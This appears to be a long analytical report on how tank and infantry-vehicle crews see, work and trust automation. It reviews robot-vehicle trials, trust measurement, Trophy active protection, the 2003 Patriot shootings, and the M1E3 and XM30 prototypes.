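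The connection between the crew and the robot worked over about one kilometre, but the screens did not show its range. When it failed, the crew received only a notice of the failure. The robot's software could support rules for what to do after losing contact, but Wingman did not use them, so the crew had to wait. A lost connection therefore adds to the waiting time in the models of supervision, and even an idle and attentive operator cannot shorten that added wait.

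Partial automation also makes a robot's behaviour harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues give the example of a commander who sees a robot leave its planned route. The operator may have steered it away on purpose, or the software may have gone wrong. A commander who is too busy to ask won't know whether to trust the operator, correct the robot or stop it. A simple map symbol showing whether the operator or the software is driving would remove some of this uncertainty.

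The Army stopped the Robotic Combat Vehicle programme in 2025, during a wider restructuring, but it is still interested in uncrewed systems. *LaNeve to industry* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army renamed its Futures and Concepts Command "Futures and Autonomous Systems" in October 2026. The new name does not show which ground robots the Army will buy, or how many people will run each one.

### Relief for drivers but not for lookouts

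Wingman's robot operators had time to spare while their commanders worked through menus. *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives* (Stevenson, 2025) describes a similar imbalance in a much larger study by the University of Alabama and the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center. The study's 240 participants were local adults, not military crews, and only three had ever served in the armed forces.

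Forty teams of six took part, with a driver and a lookout in each of three simulated vehicles. The convoy followed a straight road for 16 minutes while everyone searched for assigned objects, such as a particular vehicle or pedestrian. The lookouts also matched shapes on a tablet, to imitate the constant monitoring in military work. Each team drove four times: without help, with vehicles that drove themselves, with detection software for the lead vehicle's lookout, and with both.

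The drivers rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging about 41 without help and 31 when the vehicles drove themselves. The lookouts' ratings averaged about 48 in both cases. Detection software alone hardly changed either group's average.

The last result is weak evidence against detection software, because only one lookout in three had it. Even that lookout had to keep matching shapes and confirm each object on two tablets. The study gives better evidence that automating the driving does little to help the person searching unless someone also reassigns the work. In an armoured vehicle, a driver with free time could take over part of the search if there were a screen to do it on. Stevenson reports workload but not whether the teams found more objects or trusted the automation.

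### Ways to measure trust in a team

A crew's trust is harder to measure than one gunner's. In a crew of seven, each person can trust the six others to different degrees, which makes 42 attitudes. Trust in the two robots adds another 14, and more if a soldier trusts a robot's driving but not its target recognition. Because these attitudes influence one another, Huang and colleagues propose mapping them as a network. For example, a soldier who hears a respected colleague complain about a robot may start to doubt it without having used it.

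Questionnaires work well for measuring a person's general willingness to trust machines, which changes little during a mission. They work less well for trust that changes from minute to minute, because a soldier cannot stop to fill one in during a fight. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest looking for signs of trust in what the crew already does as part of its work.

One sign of trust is how people talk. A commander who keeps asking whether someone has checked the robot's monitor probably doesn't trust the robot or doesn't trust its operator. Huang and colleagues also distinguish pushing information, which means passing it on before anyone asks, from pulling it, which means asking for it. They expect crews with more trust to push more and pull less. Another sign is how long an operator looks at the robot's status compared with how long an expert would.

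Reliance is the most direct sign of trust. Researchers can record whether operators switch the automation on, how much they alter a route the software suggests, or how often they move a camera the software has aimed. But Huang and colleagues caution that people may rely on a machine they distrust, because they have no better option or have been ordered to.

Huang and colleagues proposed these signs but had no working robotic combat vehicle or experienced crews on which to test them. Each sign also has explanations unrelated to trust.

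| Measure | Possible sign of distrust | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Low rating | Irritation with a fault that has since gone |
| Talk | Repeated questions about the robot | A new crew that is still learning its roles |
| Gaze | Constant looking at the robot's video | An operator with nothing else to do |
| Control | Frequent steering by hand | Automation that is broken or switched off |
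| Body signals | Faster heartbeat, damper skin | Effort, heat or fear |

Wingman shows that a single measure of trust could be badly misleading. A log of who controlled the gun would have recorded no reliance on automated aiming, although both crews had asked for it. A robot operator with little to do might have watched the robot constantly and appeared to distrust it, while a busier operator might have appeared to trust the same robot only because there was no time to watch it. Stated trust also failed to match behaviour in Chen and Terrence's experiment and in the simulated self-driving car.

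### Reading trust from the body

Sensors on the body could track trust without interrupting anyone. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, tested the idea on 12 people in a laboratory. A simulated system marked satellite data as showing troop movements or not, and the participants could check its decisions or spend time choosing new places to scan. They worked with four versions of the system on four separate days. Two versions were right 84 per cent of the time and the other two 67 per cent.

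Every 45 seconds, the participants rated their trust on a sliding scale. Meanwhile, sensors recorded their heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and the electrical activity and blood oxygen in their brains. Rindfuss and colleagues combined these signals with the participants' clicks and their answers to personality questionnaires. They fitted a statistical model to most of the trials and used it to predict the trust ratings in the rest.

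The model scored 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its typical error was about 13 per cent of the scale. These results are promising, but the model was trained on other trials from the same 12 people. Some participants nearly always gave high ratings and some nearly always gave low ones, so part of the score may come from learning each person's usual level. The model was less accurate for people whose trust swung widely, with a typical error of 21 per cent of the scale for one of them.

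Rindfuss and colleagues trained the model to predict what people said about their trust. When a soldier's words and actions disagree, the model therefore cannot show which of them reflects the soldier's trust, because at best it predicts what the soldier would say. They also acknowledge that how participants divided their attention depends on workload as well as trust. A moving vehicle would add vibration, heat and fear, and the crew would have to wear the sensors under their helmets.

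For now, an army would learn more by recording several simpler measures at once, along with whether the automation was available, whether it was right and how busy the operator was. Frequent takeovers by a gunner show well-calibrated trust if they happen only when the software is wrong, but suggest distrust if they happen just as often when it is right.

### What specialists and officers say

McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, asked 12 people an open-ended question about what would make them trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. The respondents worked for the research company Sonalysts and had military backgrounds in command and control, but the researchers did not choose them for experience in armoured vehicles. The company wanted the answers for designing a simulator.

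Three of the 12 said they would want to understand how the system reached its decisions. Two mentioned a record of good performance, and two wanted the system to indicate when it could not handle a problem. One wanted to see the raw sensor data. Two said that erratic or apparently wrong actions would damage their trust, and one said surprises would.

With 12 respondents, each person accounts for 8 per cent, so the order of these answers means little. Someone who did not mention past performance may still care about it. Five respondents did not use any autonomous systems, so some answers were probably guesses about how they would react. The wish for raw data has some support from Wingman, where a gunner who had to work with the machine asked to switch between cameras.

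Some respondents set limits on the machine's role that would apply however well it performed. One wanted a human to take part in every decision about weapons, navigation or anything else that could injure or kill. Another said it would never be legal for a machine to replace the human in the decision to fire.

Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert. They chose officers from headquarters and units to hear a range of views, and report themes and quotations without percentages. In general, the officers were uncomfortable with giving core military functions to fully autonomous machines. They preferred to speak of machines "optimising" soldiers' work instead of replacing soldiers, and some doubted that human-machine teams would hold up in combat.

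These statements do not necessarily contradict the Wingman crews' request for more automation, because the two groups were considering different things. The crews wanted a machine to turn the gun towards a target that a person had marked. The commander would still have authorised the shot and the gunner would still have fired. The exercise did not require anyone to accept what the officers and the two Sonalysts respondents resisted, so it cannot show whether soldiers would keep to those limits in a fight. A survey that asks about "autonomous weapons" in general could record opposition from people who would gladly use automatic aiming.

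### Resistance to change, or good judgement?

Some of the Australian evidence supports the view that armies resist machines for cultural reasons. Officers described their army as a light infantry force that prizes close combat and soldiers who are "brilliant at the basics". Robots threaten that identity because they would do more of the fighting while people directed them. One participant saw a risk that artificial intelligence would "take people away from interesting tasks", which Neads and colleagues take to mean combat.

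The same attitude affected how the Army presented a trial of M113 armoured carriers that could drive without a crew. Supporters justified the robot by the number of soldiers it could deliver, since freeing two seats would let eight infantry soldiers join an assault instead of six. Neads and colleagues think officers may accept automation if it helps them do their job. One cavalry officer said he cared about what technology could do, not about the technology itself.

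Other evidence suggests that reluctant officers' doubts about the equipment are often justified. During a British exercise, a digital map system had too little bandwidth and showed some friendly units in the wrong places. Staff began checking every position by radio and eventually went back to paper maps. Australian officers told Neads and colleagues that they also switched off or ignored digital systems that fell short of their expectations.

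Huang and colleagues interviewed two US Army majors who had generally avoided the digital map screens in their armoured vehicles during operations and used paper maps, a GPS device and the radio instead. The symbols were hard to read and slow to update, and the screen was difficult to control precisely in a moving vehicle. Without knowing these reasons, a researcher might have attributed their behaviour to old-fashioned habits.

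In the trials, too, crews had good reasons to doubt the machines. A gun had fired too high and kept firing when it should have stopped, so crews who felt unsafe beside it were not resisting change. The Wingman crews also liked the feature that had helped them in the simulator, which suggests they did not dislike automation in general. But they were eight people trying a prototype for a week, and nobody was proposing to take away their jobs, whereas officers thinking about the future of their profession have more to lose.

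Both explanations can apply to the same officer. Neads and colleagues note that people usually forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's, so they may permanently switch off a machine for a fault that would lead them to give a soldier more training. Lack of training can also make a system that works well look bad. An Australian artillery officer said that no officer above captain would use the army's digital command system because they had not learned how.

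An army could test whether crews avoid a system because of sound judgment or because of culture or habit. It would give the same crews a reliable version and a faulty one, train them equally on both, and not tell them which was which. Crews who judge well should soon use the reliable version more. If they avoided both equally, even after seeing how often each was right, culture or habit would be the better explanation.

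Such a trial requires an army to look for its systems' faults and let users see them. One Australian officer complained that the army was not testing its networks' security thoroughly because it feared that any weaknesses it found would undermine users' confidence. Soldiers who trusted those networks therefore had no better grounds for doing so than other soldiers had for not trusting them.

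## Automation in service and prototypes with troops

### Weapons that fire before the crew can decide

Israeli tank crews have fought for more than a decade with Trophy, an active protection system made by the Israeli company Rafael, on their turrets. It shoots down incoming rockets and missiles without human approval. Trophy is a "hard kill" system, meaning that it destroys the incoming weapon. Feickert (2016), in *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*, also uses the term "active protection system" for "soft kill" systems, which jam or mislead a missile.

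Trophy's radar detects an object, and its computer classifies the object and calculates its path. A launcher then turns and fires what The Jerusalem Post calls a shotgun-type blast. Military Machine, an enthusiasts' website and so a weak source, puts the whole process at less than 100 milliseconds. The true figure can't be much longer if the system works at short range, because a rocket-propelled grenade flying at 250 metres a second covers 100 metres in 0.4 seconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button in response to an expected signal, and longer to judge what the signal means.

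The same grenade travels 25 metres in 100 milliseconds, so on that figure Trophy would be too slow to stop a shot fired from any closer. It also does not stop a fighter who runs up and places a charge by hand, so somebody still has to watch the ground beside the tank. At the grenade's speed, a guided missile fired from three kilometres away would take about 12 seconds to arrive. A driver could use that time to reverse behind a house if someone noticed the launch.

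Globes' *Anti-tank missile defense system makes debut* (2014) reports that every Merkava 4 leaving the army's tank plant since late 2010 has carried Trophy. The system first succeeded in combat on 1 March 2011, when it stopped a rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank near the Gaza border. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israeli tanks operated without losses in the 2014 Gaza war. The National Interest's *Israel's Iron Dome, Tank Edition*, written during that war, noted that few of the 48 Israeli soldiers killed by then were tank crew, although missiles had killed many of the others. The worst missile attack killed seven soldiers in an armoured personnel carrier.

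This is good evidence that Trophy worked, but the comparison with personnel carriers exaggerates its effect, because a Merkava also has much thicker armour. The absence of losses also doesn't show how many missiles Hamas fired at tanks, how many would have missed anyway or how many Trophy failed to stop. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, cautions in *Active Protection Systems (APS) Program* that a vehicle may be damaged or its crew hurt even after a successful interception.

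The danger to soldiers on foot is harder to assess. Trophy fires metal at an incoming missile a short distance from the tank, and the missile may explode there too. The Marine Corps Gazette's *Trophy Active Protective System* (2018) warned that any active protection system may endanger infantry working close to tanks. Firing tests can show where the fragments go, but not how often infantry will be there, which depends on how closely they follow the tank through a town.

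The crew gets most of the protection from Trophy while the infantry bears much of this risk, so the infantry's acceptance of the system matters as well as the crew's. An infantry platoon leader might prefer to keep soldiers farther from the tank, but then the crew loses the people who would spot a fighter in the tank's dead space.

Israeli crews had strong reasons to accept Trophy. Hezbollah's missiles had done so much damage in 2006 that some commentators doubted whether tanks had a future against guerrillas. Brigadier General Shmuel Olansky, the army's chief armour officer, recalled people saying before the 2014 operation that the tanks belonged in a museum. Crews were therefore comparing Trophy with having no way to stop a missile, whereas a gunner compares target-finding software with his or her own eyesight.

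Trophy also leaves crews to decide whether to shoot back. Its radar can work out where a shot came from and pass the position to other vehicles, according to Australian Defence Magazine. In the same magazine, an Israeli major describes a 2014 attack that came during a briefing in a house in Gaza, with a tank parked outside. Everyone heard a loud bang and at first did not understand it. The people Trophy protected learned about the engagement only after it was over. Crews can control the interception only beforehand, by choosing whether to have the system switched on with infantry nearby.

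According to DOT&E, the US Army evaluated three systems of this type for the Stryker, its eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, and selected none of them. One was a medium-sized version of Trophy.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, an American air defence system, shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its operators sit in a windowless shelter and see the sky only on a radar display, so they depend on indirect vision even more than a tank crew with its hatches shut. In 2003 they had authority over an automated weapon and, unlike Trophy's users, had some time to use that authority.

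On the night of 22 March a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The operators had seen the Tornado displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and believed it was heading for theirs. The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The board found that the software's criteria for such a missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq might have. Patriot had also sent the Tornado a coded request to identify itself and received no reply, probably because the aircraft's transponder had failed.

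The crew had about a minute to decide. They could have tried a second, unencrypted identification mode, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. They could have asked other units what was flying there, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had only a radio relay through another battery and lacked the wider air picture. They could also have waited, and the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their procedures were to fire without delay, and waiting was hard because they thought a missile was aimed at them.

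Two days later an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar after the aircraft's instruments warned that a radar was tracking it. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre explains that batteries were by then keeping their launchers on standby so that a person had to act before any shot. When a false missile track appeared, an officer at a headquarters ordered a battery to make its launchers ready, but did not mean for it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready. The Wingman gunners had a harmless version of this problem when they didn't realise that their mount had changed modes.

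The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It judged the system a success against Iraqi missiles but found weaknesses in identifying friendly aircraft and in sharing information between units. It also found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Such procedures made sense for a massed missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and there were nine ballistic missile attacks.

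With so many friendly aircraft, even very good software gives false alerts. If it had mislabelled one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missile tracks alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alerts would have been wrong. Operators trained on simulated missile raids would probably have trusted those alerts too much, like gunners trained on a range full of targets.

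The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, studied the problem after the shootings and doubted that control alone would be enough. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that people are poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in correctly at short notice. The Army had automated Patriot's tasks first and given its operators whatever was left, without checking whether people could do that job. In earlier tests, the software had sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training did little to prepare crews for this.

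Hawley complained that training drilled crews in fixed procedures when they needed practice in judging doubtful tracks. That judgement takes years to build, and the Army made this harder by regularly moving soldiers between jobs. A crew without it will approve whatever the software recommends, so the system is fully automatic in practice even though a person presses the button.

Hawley and the board addressed different parts of the failure. A more expert crew might have doubted the Tornado track, but would still have lacked the identification codes and air picture needed to resolve the doubt. A poorly trained crew would have benefited from the codes and picture only if it thought to use them within a minute. On the night of 22 March, the crew had very little independent information, and its training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

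### Drones make the two cases more alike

Trophy largely avoided Patriot's problem because nothing friendly in the air looked like an incoming missile. Small drones change this, and in 2024 Rafael unveiled a version of Trophy that can better engage them (Trevithick, 2026, *Our First Glimpse At The M1E3 Abrams Next-Gen Tank Demonstrator*). Iron Fist, another Israeli system, can also destroy some attacking drones, and the US Army plans to put it on its new vehicles.

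Armies now fly their own drones around their tanks. Both candidates for the XM30, the US Army's next infantry fighting vehicle, can launch flying munitions. An active protection system on such a vehicle must therefore distinguish an enemy drone from one that a neighbouring vehicle has just launched, and heat or shape may not be enough to tell them apart.

Crews also have more time to react to drones. A drone approaching at 20 metres a second from 200 metres away arrives in ten seconds, while the rocket fired from 100 metres arrives in less than half a second. An army could have the crew confirm the shot in that time, but a crew with one radar track and ten seconds would be worse off than the Patriot operators. The army might do better to make friendly drones identify themselves automatically and to use the fully automatic mode only for fast objects.

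### Nomad and the trip from hatch to screen

In the early 2000s, US Army tank commanders had a digital map that showed friendly vehicles and known enemy positions, but the screen was inside the vehicle and the commanders wanted to keep their heads outside. AFCEA's *For Tankers, The Eyes Have It*, an article in a military electronics magazine, reports that a commander might drop from the hatch to the screen and come back up as many as 80 times an hour.

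Eighty trips an hour is one every 45 seconds. If each look took five seconds, the commander would spend 11 per cent of the hour with no direct view from the hatch. At 60 miles an hour, the highest speed the article mentions, the vehicle would travel about 134 metres during each look. The article does not say who counted the trips, and "up to 80" presumably describes a busy hour. Even so, the figure supports the simulator finding that a useful screen draws commanders away from the outside view, and it comes from vehicles with working hatches.

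As a remedy, the American company Microvision offered Nomad, a small see-through display worn in front of one eye that let the commander read the map while looking out. Later versions could also show the gunner's sight and the driver's thermal camera. After trials at two training centres, the Army sent 100 sets to Iraq with an infantry brigade from November 2003. The article calls the users tank commanders, but the brigade rode mainly in Strykers.

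Captain Brian Vile, an operations officer in another brigade that tested Nomad, thought that monitors and viewports could not replace a first-hand look. He supported the idea but listed several faults. The single-colour picture made some map symbols hard to tell apart and was too small for reading messages easily. A cable got in the way whenever the commander moved in or out of the hatch. Fitting the eyepiece took time and training, and a commander whose display was badly mounted would soon dismiss it as useless.

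This is one officer's opinion, but it is more informative than most published praise for vehicle displays because the officer described what went wrong and how users responded. Microvision had already changed the design after earlier complaints. The new version weighed less than half a pound, adjusted its own brightness and had a longer cable and better waterproofing. Commanders had stopped wearing the first version because it was heavy or out of line with the eye, but the number who stopped could have been misread as a sign that they distrusted digital maps.

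Nomad reduced the need to move the head, but it could not ensure that the commander's attention stayed on the road or the tree line. A person can stare at a map symbol on a see-through display and miss the soldier standing behind it. The article gives no figures for how quickly commanders noticed things with and without Nomad. Nomad also left the commander's head exposed, so at best it saved attention without adding protection.

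### Helmets that show the view through armour

Like the display that Honeywell tested in a Bradley, the IronVision helmet display from the Israeli company Elbit Systems shows the wearer the view from outside cameras, so the hatch can stay shut. Elbit presented IronVision in 2016 and advertised almost no delay between a head movement and the matching change in the picture.

The Israeli army received its first Merkava Barak tanks, which include the helmet, in September 2023. The Barak is an upgraded Merkava 4 with more cameras, new touchscreens and software that helps the crew find targets. It still has a crew of four, most of them in the turret. It is a far smaller step than an unmanned turret, because the commander can still take off the helmet and look out of the hatch.

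The choice also makes the Barak a promising test of how far cameras can replace an open hatch. Within weeks of receiving the tank, the army was at war in Gaza, where snipers and drones gave commanders strong reasons to stay inside. If Barak commanders wore the helmet for hours and opened the hatch less than commanders of older Merkavas in the same streets, that would be strong evidence that the helmet restored much of the view. Continuing to open the hatch would suggest that the picture lacked something they needed.

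Most public information about the helmet comes from Elbit and the defence ministry, and much of it dates from before the war. Their accounts establish that the army bought the helmet and expected it to help commanders see from under armour, but not how often commanders wore it in Gaza, whether it made them sick or how well they judged distance through it. The Dutch experiments with helmet displays are a good reason to investigate these questions.

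Russia's T-14, which appeared in public in 2015, went further by seating its crew of three in a protected compartment in the front of the hull and leaving the turret unmanned. A decade of service could have shown how crews manage without a commander in the turret, but Russia never fielded the tank in large numbers. Trevithick (2026), in *M1E3 Next-Gen Abrams Tank Production Could Begin Next Year*, describes its operational service as very limited at best. In 2024 Sergei Chemezov, the head of the state company that controls its maker, said the tank was too expensive for the army to use it much in Ukraine.

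The T-14's absence from battle is weak evidence against unmanned turrets, because cost, unreliable engines or a wish to keep a prestigious tank out of enemy hands could each explain that absence. The tank's existence also does not show that crews could fight well in it. Russian state media reported that the army had tested it in Syria, but its presence there is not evidence of what its commander could see.

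In August 2026 the Spanish company Indra unveiled a "transparent armour" system for crews inside the hull. Hill (2026), in *Indra unveils AR 'transparent armour' tech for military vehicles*, describes it as an augmented reality system designed to provide 360-degree coverage. The cameras are meant to cover every direction, but the wearer can still look in only one at a time, and the driving experiments showed that delay, compression and loss of depth also matter. Until soldiers have compared the system with periscopes or an open hatch on the same ground, it is best treated as a new product with no performance record.

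### What the M1E3 crew can see

The US Army is now close to seating whole tank crews in the hull, as the T-14's designers planned. It displayed an early prototype of the M1E3, the successor to today's Abrams, in Detroit in January 2026. The prototype has three seats in the front of the hull, an unmanned turret and an autoloader.

Army Recognition's *U.S. Army unveils first M1E3 Abrams prototype previewing next-generation tank* reports that the turret has no hatches or periscopes. Cameras around the hull and turret replace the glass blocks that a commander used to look through. A stabilised sight with daylight and thermal cameras sits on the roof. Trevithick notes that the designers could send the pictures to a helmet display and add information to them, but this feature is not confirmed for the finished tank.

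The front of the hull still has two hatches, where older versions have only the driver's. A crew member could presumably look out of one on a road march or while parking, and listen for drones at a halt. The hatches would be much less useful to a commander in a fight. The turret behind them blocks the view to the rear, and anyone looking out would have to keep clear of the gun as it turned. When the tank is behind a low rise with only its turret showing, a person in a hull hatch sees the bank in front, as the driver does now, while the roof cameras have a view over it.

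The hatches preserve some direct vision but not the commander's old view. They also don't replace the loader, who watches half the horizon and is the most likely air guard. If one of the three M1E3 crew members acts as air guard from a hull hatch, the other two have to drive, command and watch the screens.

The prototype may be a poor guide to these details. Its turret is a modified shell from an old M1A1, and the Army has said the final tank will have a completely new turret and a heavily modified or new hull. The hatches could move, disappear or become easier to use.

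The programme's managers have talked more about how easy the tank is to operate. The driver steers with a video game controller, and Colonel Ryan Howell, the programme manager, told Fox News that a young soldier now needs only 30 seconds of training to drive it, instead of days or weeks. That may be enough to learn to move the tank, but it is hardly enough to learn to judge the width of a gap through cameras, a task that slowed even the practised drivers on the 2001 barrel course.

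Grey Dynamics' *M1E3 Abrams* describes a tank whose soldiers can rearrange the roles of the crew stations, and which a smaller crew can drive and fire. Army Recognition reports that one person can do both, although the Army does not intend this for normal use. This would be valuable if two of the three crew members were wounded. It is weak evidence about crew size, because driving and firing are the easiest tasks for a designer to bring to one seat. The Israeli two-person crews could drive and fire too, but they had trouble when the commander also had to lead another tank.

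Colonel Todd Hertling, whose brigade will test the M1E3, called the tank's unmanned turret a "game changer" and expected a crew of three to work more effectively than a crew of four. He also praised its 360-degree awareness system. These were expectations, since he was speaking in August 2026, before his brigade had received either the M1E3 or the XM30, according to Breaking Defense's *Army's Iron Horse brigade prepares to test M1E3, XM30 prototypes*.

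### The two XM30 candidates

The XM30 is meant to replace the Bradley, and two companies are competing to build it. General Dynamics Land Systems offers the Wolf and American Rheinmetall the Lynx. Both vehicles have a remotely operated turret with a 50-millimetre gun, and the crew of two and up to six passengers all ride in the hull (Trevithick, 2026, *Competing Bradley Fighting Vehicle Replacement Prototypes Delivered To The U.S. Army*).

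| Vehicle | Where people sit | View with hatches shut | Place to look out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkava Barak | Three in the turret, driver in the hull | Glass, cameras and helmet display | Commander's turret hatch |
| M1E3 early prototype | Three in the front of the hull | Cameras | Two hatches on the hull |
| XM30 candidates | Two crew and up to six passengers in the hull | All-round awareness system | Not yet clear |

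The Army also wants the XM30 to control robotic vehicles. In the Wingman trials, one robot needed two people, an operator and a gunner. The XM30 has only two crew members, who must also drive and fight their own vehicle. Either the robots would have to require far less attention than Wingman's did, or someone else would have to help.

The Army has explored whether passengers could provide that help. In September 2023, soldiers from the 1st Cavalry Division fought simulated missions in Michigan, some as the XM30's crew and others as infantry in the back. Heaton (2023) explains in *Soldier touchpoint supports XM30 combat vehicle program* that the Army wanted to know which of the crew's tasks an infantry soldier could take over. Engineers interviewed the soldiers after each mission and measured which arrangement best met the mission's goals. The experiment was a sensible way to study the question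 raised by the Israeli simulations, but Heaton's article doesn't report the results.

Whatever the results were, the soldier helping the crew at a screen leaves with the rest of the squad when the infantry get out to fight. That is often the most dangerous moment, when the vehicle has stopped near the enemy and the crew must watch for friendly soldiers on every side. The Army could leave that soldier behind, but the XM30 would then in effect have a crew of three and a squad of five instead of six.

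In January 2024, a dozen infantry soldiers spent two weeks with full-size mock-ups, timing how fast a squad could get out and discussing where to put the panels that show passengers the outside (Heaton, 2024, *Soldier touchpoint guides XM30 design*). Passengers who have watched the ground on a screen should be less disoriented when the ramp drops. American Rheinmetall's *Why Lynx XM30?* goes much further and claims that crews and squads "are no longer constrained by time, fog, or friction". No display has achieved this, and no test could measure it. A buyer could ask something narrower, such as whether soldiers who have used the panels point towards the enemy more accurately as they step off the ramp.

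### The trials of late 2026

General Dynamics delivered its first Wolf to Aberdeen Proving Ground on 21 August 2026, and American Rheinmetall announced the delivery of its first Lynx on 1 September. Each company planned to send seven more for soldiers to use. *Test Plans Change, Small Distinctions Emerge Between XM30 Bradley Replacement Prototypes* (Tegler, 2026) reports that by 12 October prototypes were at both Aberdeen and Fort Hood, the Texas base of the 1st Cavalry Division. On 13 October, *The Lynx XM30 is making its case* (Ceder, 2026) reported that soldiers had begun operating the Lynx after initial safety tests.

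The M1E3 was running slightly behind. In August the Army expected the same brigade to receive four early prototypes before the end of the year, plus an undisclosed number from General Dynamics. Earlier in 2026, the division's commander, Major General Thomas Feltey, said that two platoons would receive the XM30 and one the M1E3. According to DefenseScoop's *Army's premier armored division to put new tank, infantry combat vehicle* (2026), the platoons would then take the vehicles to the National Training Center in California in spring 2027 to shoot, move and communicate across the desert. Tegler reports that test plans have changed, so this schedule may have moved.

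The work in late 2026 therefore mostly tests whether the vehicles are safe and whether soldiers can learn to operate them. Joint Forces News' *American Rheinmetall Delivers First Lynx XM30 to US Army* says that soldiers will move from safety checks to field manoeuvres and then to large simulated battles. Only those later stages can reveal much about what a crew fails to notice. Desert terrain also gives cameras long, open views. Towns, where Israeli simulator crews hit obstacles, would be a much harder test of the view close to the hull.

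Published soldier feedback is scarce and almost entirely favourable. Howell quoted a soldier who had helped with the M1E3 and said he would have stayed in the Army if he had known he could work on such a tank. One sergeant in the 2023 simulator wished that the Bradley already had some of the XM30's features, and another in 2024 expected a "massive upgrade in lethality". All three remarks came through the Army's programme manager or press office, and none concerns what the soldier could see. In October, a vice president of the company that makes the Lynx announced that soldiers had the vehicle.

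This does not mean that the soldiers were insincere or that the Army ignores criticism. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said early prototypes were meant to let armoured brigades report what did not work while the company could still change it. He mentioned the seats, the gunnery and the autoloader. But the public record will make the vehicles look better than they do to the people testing them, because this criticism goes to engineers and press releases carry the praise.

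Funding makes the spring trial more important. Brigadier General Troy Denomy, who oversees the programme, told Breaking Defense that the Army might choose between the Wolf and the Lynx afterwards, or keep both if neither was clearly better. The trial can show which vehicle has the better cameras or controls, but because both have the same crew size and the same kind of turret, it cannot show what either crew lost by leaving the turret. Israel's Carmel competition had the same limitation.

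To learn that, the brigade could send a platoon of Bradleys and a platoon of today's Abrams through the same ambushes as the new vehicles. Observers would record when each enemy came within view, who noticed it first, whether they did so by eye, on a screen or from a software alert, and each time a crew member opened a hatch. If M1E3 crews spotted nearby infantry later than Abrams crews but distant vehicles sooner, the Army would know to improve the cameras that cover the ground beside the hull. Counting only battles won would not reveal this, because the new vehicles also have different sights and software, and the XM30 has a much larger gun than the Bradley.

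Most crews will keep their current view for years whatever the result, because the Army plans to buy at least 108 XM30s by the end of fiscal year 2031 and has about 2,500 Bradleys.

### Rare failures and unpublished ones

A trial of a few weeks can reveal a cable that catches on a hatch, but it is much less likely to reveal an error like the one that killed the Tornado's crew. Patriot shot friendly aircraft twice in about 41,000 flights, or roughly once in 20,000. If the Army had tested Patriot beforehand by flying 1,000 friendly aircraft past it under the same conditions, there would have been a 95 per cent chance of seeing no shootings. The true rate per encounter was higher, because not every flight in the war passed near a battery, but an army would still need a very large trial to be confident of finding the problem.

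Years of service provide that volume and also show how people adapt to a system. Crews learn which alerts to ignore, infantry learn how far to stand from a tank, and commanders stop using a display that hurts their eyes. These habits may make a system safer or more dangerous than it was in its trials. A crew that has seen Trophy stop several rockets may cross a street it would once have avoided, which would be overtrust unless Trophy stops nearly everything.

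Outsiders cannot tell how reliable Trophy is, because the army keeps the necessary figures secret. Twenty interceptions in a row would not prove that it was almost perfect, since a system that failed 14 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing such a run. Outsiders rarely know even whether a run was unbroken. An army has good reason to hide how often its protection fails and from which directions, since an enemy would target those weaknesses. Rafael, which sells Trophy abroad, has a commercial reason to publicise the successes.

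How much becomes public also depends on who was harmed. The Patriot shootings killed aircrew from another country and another service, both of which were entitled to demand an explanation. Outsiders know about the missing codes and the equipment still in transit because of the British inquiry's findings. If an active protection system wounds an infantry soldier from the same brigade, or a commander relying on cameras drives over one, the army that owns the vehicle may never share its investigation with outsiders.
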